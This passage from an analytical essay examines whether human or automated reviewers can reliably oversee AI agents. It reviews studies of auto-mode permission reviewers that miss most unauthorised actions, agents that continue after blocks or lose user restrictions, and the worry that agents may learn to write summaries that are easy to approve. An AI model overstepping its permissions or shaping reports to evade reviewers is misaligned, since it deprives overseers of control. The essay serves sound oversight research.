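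Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report the least favourable result in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, the first independent evaluation of auto mode. They wrote 128 requests to delete branches, cancel jobs, restart services or clear out stored files. In a typical request, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where other people's jobs have similar names. Fixed rules determined which targets the user had authorised, and a Claude model judged each of the agent's 253 actions against them. A person who checked 50 of the judgements agreed with 44.

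| | Unauthorised actions | Blocked | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen by the reviewer | 91 | 27 | 30% |
| Skipped review as file edits | 51 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 142 | 27 | 19% |

Auto mode missed 81% of the unauthorised actions. The reviewer also blocked 32% of the authorised actions it saw. The same agent completed 29.7% of tasks safely without any checks and only 32.8% in auto mode.

Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The 81% may also exaggerate the effect of skipping file edits, because a file inside the project stood in for a cloud storage service in their simulation, and the agent could "delete" stored objects by editing it. A real storage service wouldn't respond to such an edit. But some real projects keep files that control live systems, and the 70% miss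 rate among actions the reviewer saw doesn't depend on skipped edits. Anthropic has added many rules since the test in April, so the current version may do better.

### Effects that the command doesn't show

An automated reviewer that reads only the command has the same difficulty as a person who reads only the prompt. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes only files that the computer can recreate, but in another the same command deletes the source code and its history, because a file in that project defines "clean" differently.

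To measure the problem, they built 102 tasks in which an ordinary request runs a tool with a harmful effect hidden inside it, and gave each a harmless twin with the same request and command. They also built a reviewer that runs each command in an isolated copy first, sees which files it changed, and then keeps or reverses the result. They compared this with auto mode inside Claude Code:

| Reviewer | Tasks harmed, existing benchmark | Tasks harmed, hidden effects | Harmless twins blocked |
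|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Reviewer that sees the effects | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |

Both configurations used a Chinese model as the agent and an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so the first row tests auto mode's design and rules but not the Claude model that normally applies them. A better model might interpret the project's files better, or it might just be more suspicious. But suspicion alone also leads a reviewer to block harmless actions. When Wu and colleagues withheld the effects from their own reviewer, it blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins.

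They left Auto-review out of the comparison because most of the harms in their tests happen inside the sandbox, where OpenAI's reviewer wouldn't look.

Running the command in the copy first adds only about half a second when the reviewer allows the command. But this works only for effects that stay inside the copy. A bank transfer, for example, can't be made as a test and then undone. The researchers therefore disabled outside network access. Their tests also didn't include an attacker who adapted to the method.

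### What the new argument assumes

Replacing the owner with software removes the premise that she reads each payment, but adds others that a safety case has to state.

The software must distinguish real consent from a vague instruction. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March were failures to do this, and the company hadn't found a change to the reviewer's instructions that did more good than harm. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for agents, found that auto mode allowed every action it was shown when the instruction to take that action appeared in the user's own message. This is reasonable if the user understood what she was asking for, but it gives her little protection against her own mistakes. Anthropic did design the reviewer never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to outsiders.

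Accuracy on dangerous commands can't establish that a reviewer understands consent, because the reviewer might just recognise dangerous commands. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) offers a better test. It presents each of its 40 scenarios with four different sets of facts about what the user has authorised, so a reviewer that looks only at the operation can't do well.

An automated reviewer can also lose track of what the user has allowed. If a user says "don't push", auto mode blocks the agent from publishing code until the user lifts the restriction. But the reviewer relies on rereading the conversation each time, so Anthropic warns that the restriction can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation. Summer Yue's agent lost her instruction in the same way. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any restriction that must hold.

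A second premise is that the reviewer's errors differ from the agent's. Auto mode's reviewer normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5, so if a user chooses that model for her work, the same model proposes and approves actions. Hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewer prevents a bad argument from misleading both, but both could still read "clean up old branches" too broadly. Choosing a reviewer from another company may not solve this, since Yang found that judges from different companies missed many of the same actions.

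The reviewer's rules must also fit the workplace. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, auto mode at first trusts only the project folder and the code servers already connected to it. It treats the company's other systems as external, so it blocks the agent from writing to a shared team folder in the cloud, for example, until someone adds that folder to a list of trusted systems. Leaving too much off the list causes needless blocks, while adding too much lets the agent send data to places it shouldn't. So a person still has to keep the list accurate, even though she no longer reviews individual actions.

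At the plumbing firm, the difficulty would be deciding which account numbers to accept. A rule against paying any account the owner hasn't named would stop the $6,500 fraud, but also payments to every legitimate new supplier. A rule that allowed payment to any account number on an invoice would let the fraud through. Neither rule would catch the $1,800 duplicate if the agent made the first payment in an earlier session that the reviewer can't see.

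Finally, software updates can change the reviewer's rules. Older versions of auto mode blocked the agent from publishing code directly to a project's main branch, but current ones allow it unless the content breaks another rule. A firm whose safety case relied on that block would have lost the block when the software updated. Anthropic can also change the reviewer's model from its own servers. A miss rate therefore applies only to a particular version, which the safety case should name.

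### Where people remain

People still have a role in both designs. Claude Code returns to manual approvals after repeated blocks, although any action the reviewer allows resets the count of consecutive blocks. The user can also override the reviewer by retrying a blocked action and approving it by hand.

The user may not be in a good position to judge blocked actions. Suppose again that 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. If every action reached the reviewer, then at the rates Anthropic reported in March it would block about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones, so five out of six blocks would be false alarms. Dangerous actions would still be far more common among the blocks than among ordinary prompts, so the user might pay more attention, or she might learn that the reviewer's blocks are usually wrong. None of the tests measured how well people handle these cases.

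In an unattended run, the agent has nobody to ask. In March, Anthropic said that Claude Code would end such a run once the agent reached the limit on blocks, and described the limit as a backstop against an agent that kept pushing toward something the user wouldn't want. According to its current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run, but Claude keeps working instead of stopping. The agent can therefore go on trying, and the user may find out only by reading the records. OpenAI's Auto-review stops the agent after repeated denials.

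Some requests still go to a person even when there is an automated reviewer. In auto mode, organisations can require the user's approval for particular connected services. In Codex, the user still decides whether the agent may operate other apps on their computer.

Three customers Anthropic interviewed keep more of the review for themselves. Kai Zhou of the self-driving company Nuro uses auto mode for all his coding, but reads Claude's reviews of colleagues' work before they go out. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Chad Kunsman of the payroll company Gusto leaves auto mode and checks each action himself when he works on production infrastructure because, he told Anthropic, "you're still responsible for what happens".

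### Anthropic's case and its own advice

Anthropic concluded in August that auto mode "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure it tested. But it still recommends careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure, where it said in March that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review."

The two positions are compatible, because the tests measured typical users and the advice is for careful ones. But the advice has its own human-review premise. It assumes that a user who decides to check production changes will check them well, and the August tests provide no evidence for that.

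The premise matters more because Claude Code generally has either the user or the automated reviewer check an action, not both. In manual mode, the automated reviewer doesn't check the commands that the user approves. If she stays in auto mode and adds a rule that sends certain commands to her, that rule applies before the automated reviewer would check them. So by following the advice, she replaces the software's check on those actions with her own.

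For commands like those in the experiment, she would have to catch more than 89% to do better than the software, which is close to HSE's usual 90%. She has a better chance with errors about consent, because she already knows what she meant. If the agent is about to delete branches from a shared server, the software has to infer from a few words whether she meant those branches.

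## How can human review be kept where it matters?

If a safety argument still depends on a human reviewer, the firm can try to make its premise about her true again. Most proposals would have her review fewer actions, give her more information about each one, or give her time to undo it. Showing her the dangerous actions doesn't necessarily help her recognise them, so each remedy needs its own evidence.

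### What products use, and what stays in research

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products and 59 research papers as of April 2026.

| Design | What the user does | Products using it, of 21 | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope limits | Sets which folders, services or networks the agent can reach | 16 | 4 |
| Approval during the task | Allows or refuses individual actions | 15 | 5 |
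| Written policy | Writes rules for the agent | 14 | 13 |
| Trust labels | Marks which sources of information to trust | 0 | 8 |
| Intent anchoring | Nothing, because a model compares each action with the user's request | 0 | 5 |

The last zero is hard to reconcile with Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic had introduced in March and which compares actions with what the user asked for.

Wang and colleagues also found no product with risk-adaptive approval, in which software estimates the risk of each action and asks for approval only for the risky ones. A research prototype called RTBAS had stopped every targeted attack in its tests while reducing the agent's usefulness by only 2%.

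Wang and colleagues treat the popularity of the top three designs as large-scale validation of human involvement. That seems too strong. Companies' choices show that a design is practical to build and sell, but not how many dangerous actions users stop. Wang and colleagues themselves call current human participation "broken". For example, users widen an agent's permissions whenever they click "always allow", but only two of the 21 products let them narrow those permissions again.

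### Approving a plan instead of each step

A user who approves a plan makes one decision about what the agent intends to do, instead of dozens about how it carries out the plan. People seem to engage with plans, since Claude Code users reject 39% of them. Plan approval can therefore restore the premise that somebody checks the agent's intentions, but not that somebody checks its actions.

If the plumbing firm's agent reads a fraudster's email after the owner has approved the plan, it may pay the wrong account while still appearing to follow the plan.

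In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that planning with the agent was one of the main ways the developers oversaw it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi cite that research and warn that developers treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do.

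In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four oversight strategies with 48 participants, who oversaw agents on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the strategies built around a plan. But the choice of strategy had less effect on whether participants corrected a problematic action once they could see it.

A firm could close part of this gap with software that compares each action with the approved plan and holds any that departs from it. The plan would have to list payees, account numbers and amounts, since software can't check a payment against an instruction like "pay the usual suppliers".

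The agent could also pause partway through a task for a person to check its work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model to schedule these pauses based on how long a person takes to check the work, find an error, correct it and redo the later steps. In their experiment, 48 people finished tasks 13.54% faster with these pauses than when they checked only at the end, and 39 of them preferred the pauses. The results measure speed and preference, not how many dangerous actions people stop. The model also treats an error as work to redo, which suits a badly formatted spreadsheet but not an irreversible bank transfer.

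### Asking only about irreversible or high-stakes actions

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an "approval gate" in which software first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends everything else to a person. Designers sort actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. Any action the designers didn't list also goes to a person, which is a sensible default.

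The gate restores human review of dangerous actions if it identifies them correctly. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) reports a test of a similar gate for agents that control physical machines. The gate blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval, and all of those requests went ahead without it. But the experimenters generated the approvals at random, so the test shows only that the software waits for a decision, not that a person would make the right one.

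Identifying which actions need human review is harder for an agent than waiting for approval. Yan measured how well a Claude model could label 120 software tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting data. If a user had forbidden one of these kinds of action, the model's labels would have let through 14% of the tools they should have stopped. Sending the cases it was unsure about to the user reduced this only to 11%, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes. The model also labelled whole tools instead of individual uses, so a $5 payment and a $50,000 payment through the same tool would get the same label.

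### Rules that users write for themselves

Yan's August 2026 study of 113 participants also tested whether people could protect themselves better by deciding in advance. One group approved or blocked each of the 18 actions. For a second group, an automated reviewer allowed eight actions and passed the other ten, including all seven out-of-scope ones, to the participant.

The remaining participants first wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

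| | Approved every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Out-of-scope actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Out-of-scope actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote rules blocked about 20 percentage points fewer out-of-scope actions than people who approved each action individually. The gap between the rule-writers and the automated-review group was about 15 points, but was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Some rule-writers joined later, without random assignment, but the original random sample showed a similar pattern.

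Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left those decisions to them, and then approved two thirds of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 out-of-scope actions that ran in this group. Yan's data can't show why this group approved more readily than the others, though writing rules may have made them feel protected. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so their sense of control is a poor guide to how much protection they had.

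The automated-review group's results suggest that fewer prompts don't necessarily produce more careful answers. Seven of the group's ten prompts were out of scope, but its members blocked no larger a share than people who answered all 18. The sessions averaged only about 11 minutes, so fatigue had little time to build up, and fewer prompts might still help over a full working day.

### When should an agent ask?

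An "ask" rule covers a whole category of actions, although only some of them may be worth asking about. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models the choice as a game in which, at every step, an agent chooses whether to act or ask while a person simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee it.

| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | The action runs | The action runs |
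| Agent asks | The action runs | The person can replace the action or shut the agent down |

The person can't intervene if the agent chooses to act. Overman and Bayati designed the game this way to study what would make an agent ask voluntarily.

Their main theorem applies when the two players' long-run payoffs have this form:

agent's payoff = shared part + a part that depends only on the person's behaviour

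person's payoff = shared part + a part that depends only on the agent's behaviour

Suppose the agent switches from asking to acting at some step and benefits. The person's behaviour hasn't changed, so the agent's gain must come from the shared part, and the person gains from that too. Only her own separate part could leave her worse off, so the theorem also assumes that this part doesn't fall when the agent asks less, meaning that she doesn't value the questions for their own sake. Under these conditions, extra autonomy that benefits the agent can't harm her.

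The proof is simple, but its conditions are hard to meet. The easiest way to meet them is to give both players the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. A designer would have to specify which actions are unsafe, and the theorem would not cover an agent that had learned some other goal.

A simplified version of the trade-off says that a question is worthwhile if:

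chance that the action is wrong × loss × catch rate > cost of the review

At the plumbing firm, 0.5% of payments are wrong, and each wrong payment costs $4,150 on average. An owner who catches 60% of them saves an average of $12.45 per payment she reviews. Each review takes 33 seconds, which costs about 55 cents if she values her time at $60 an hour, so she should check every payment. Even if she caught only 13.6% of the errors, she would save $2.82 per review. For an agent that mostly reads files, the same calculation would usually show that it's better to let the agent act without review.

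Overman and Bayati trained two language models to play the game on office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The agent learned to ask at 99.4% of the risky steps and only 3.9% of the safe ones. That coverage is excellent, but the second model stood in for the person, and the outcome was always safe if the agent asked and the second model looked. The test therefore had its own human-review premise, a catch rate of 100%.

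### Delaying actions so that somebody can undo them

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, recycle bins and dry runs, which show what an action would do without doing it. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, and a chance to undo the action afterwards. Yan didn't test this idea.

A delay before an agent acts restores the safety argument's premise that a person has time to intervene. But the action still runs unless she objects, whereas an approval prompt blocks it until she agrees. A ten-second countdown might therefore protect her less than a prompt she barely reads.

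Longer delays are more useful because other checks can run in the meantime. The plumbing firm could schedule every payment for the following afternoon and have a program compare the queue with its purchase orders overnight. The owner would see only the mismatches, including the $1,800 duplicate, before any money left the account. Suppliers would be paid a day later, which most would hardly notice.

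### Showing effects instead of commands

Giving reviewers better information is the remedy with the most direct evidence of raising the catch rate. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers approved 24.2% of unsafe requests when the prompt showed the consequence, less than half the share approved with a short description. The prompt that shows the consequence quotes the user's original restriction, gives the exact action and states its combined effect. These facts come from a monitor that records what the agent did and which files it used, not from the agent's own account.

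The volunteers always saw correct statements of the consequences, but a real monitor has to work these out itself. In a separate test, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported the other six as unknown. If a reviewer refused 76% of the flagged violations, the rate at which the volunteers refused unsafe requests, and caught none of the others, the monitor and reviewer together would stop about 68% of all violations.

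The monitor did better when it could block actions without human approval. One agent caused unauthorised effects in 52 of 120 runs without this blocking and in six with it, while the number of harmless tasks it completed fell only from 104 to 100. Hossain and colleagues suggest reserving human review for cases the monitor labels unknown. There could be many such cases in practice, because many tools don't keep complete records. When some records were missing, blocking every unknown case cut the completion rate for harmless tasks to 76.7%.

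The display also didn't help volunteers catch violations that depended on a chain of steps. They approved seven of 30 such violations whether they saw the consequence or a plain log.

A clearer screen can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found this with a redesigned view of an agent's activity, which helped people find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. Firms therefore shouldn't judge a new approval screen by how fast or confident reviewers are.

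### Testing reviewers with planted cases

Planting known errors among ordinary requests, as Anthropic did in its experiment, shows whether the reviewer catches dangerous actions, as the safety argument assumes. If the reviewer misses them, planting errors doesn't by itself restore that premise.

Planted errors might also raise the catch rate, since people did better in the studies where a large share of the requests were bad. If the plumbing firm added 20 fake payments a month to its 400 real ones, the share of bad payments would rise from 0.5% to about 5%, and reviewing the fakes would take the owner 11 more minutes a month. If the planted payments made her more careful, the measured catch rate would hold only while the planting continued. The software must cancel any planted payment she approves.

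Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi call planted errors "canaries" and suggest that a reviewer who misses one should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. They also propose watching for other warning signs, such as reviews getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same. They acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start trying to score well on whatever is measured. A reviewer who knows her manager times her could leave each invoice open for 30 seconds without reading it.

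### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's central argument is that "oversight degrades the overseer". To judge an agent's action, a person has to know the work, pay attention and understand what the agent has done so far. As the agent takes over, she practises the work less and follows it less closely, so she is least prepared when a rare failure requires her to step in. Rules such as Article 14 of the EU AI Act list what overseers must be able to do, but barely address whether people realistically can.

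They also describe a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, agents may learn to write summaries that are easy to approve instead of informative.

The evidence supports the direction of this effect better than its size. Much of it comes from older kinds of automation or from people using chatbots, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi don't measure how fast the skills of people who oversee agents decline. Their remedies are also proposals that they haven't tested:

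- Interfaces could make the reviewer record her own judgement before she sees the agent's recommendation, or ask what assumption her approval rests on. They could also group related actions so that she can judge them together.
- Employers could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers between tasks and split long shifts of oversight among several people.
- Training could cover the errors to expect and how to notice flagging attention. Reviewers would also regularly do the underlying work without AI.

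These measures are meant to keep the catch rate from falling. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi add that a reviewer shouldn't benefit from approving the work, which is difficult in a nine-person firm where the owner wants the bills paid. The reviewer could still enter one batch of payments by hand each month and swap reviewing duties with a colleague every other week.

### Spending the attention on limits instead

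One could reply that a firm shouldn't rely for its safety on a skill that fades. An owner who draws up a list of approved payees in advance has protection that doesn't depend on how tired she is later. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that a user's direct rule conveys intent more reliably than a model's guess. Software can check whether a file is inside a permitted folder without interpreting anyone's wishes.

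This seems right for any limit that software can enforce exactly. But many written policies are instructions that the agent interprets, and an agent can misread or lose them. Wang and colleagues also cite a system that writes enforceable rules automatically, which found only about 71% of the rules needed.

Another difficulty is that people often won't commit to a firm rule, as Yan's participants show. Only 10 of 35 chose a "never" rule for private information, though it would have blocked every out-of-scope reading of bank records and messages without blocking anything the task required. Participants couldn't have known this in advance, and "ask" must have looked like the cautious choice.

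Limits also leave the hardest cases for the reviewer. With a good payee list, the owner would mostly review new suppliers and disputed bills, which are rare and need her knowledge of the business. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi would expect her to be out of practice with such cases. A firm should probably set the limits first, then use the time saved to check the remaining cases properly.

### What evidence would justify relaxing review?

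The Singapore Consensus would let developers relax approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability, instead of giving it autonomy by default. Its guidance on human oversight doesn't specify how reliable the agent must be.

Users' confidence is weak evidence, even though Salerno and colleagues found that it often leads them to step back. Past approvals aren't much better. Wang and colleagues mention a system that predicts users' permission decisions with 85.1% accuracy, but a system that learns from careless approvals will probably repeat them.

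The firm needs to know how often the agent proposes a wrong payment, counting both those the owner refused and those the owner approved by mistake. The number of correct payments needed depends on what an error would cost.

Suppose the owner can afford to lose $1,000 a month. At $4,150 per error, she could tolerate about one wrong payment in 1,660. To be 95% confident that the agent is that reliable, she would need about 5,000 payments in a row without a wrong proposal, which would take more than a year. Her current agent proposes two wrong payments a month, so it would fail this test almost at once.

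The standard is much lower for small payments. If 200 payments a month are under $200 and go to suppliers on her list, five errors would cost at most $1,000, so she could tolerate an error in one of every 40. About 120 correct payments would be enough evidence of that rate, and they would take less than three weeks to collect. She could then stop approving these payments individually and keep checking a random few, in case the agent's work changes. She may never complete the year-long record for the larger payments, because the developer will probably replace the model before then and she would have to start counting again.
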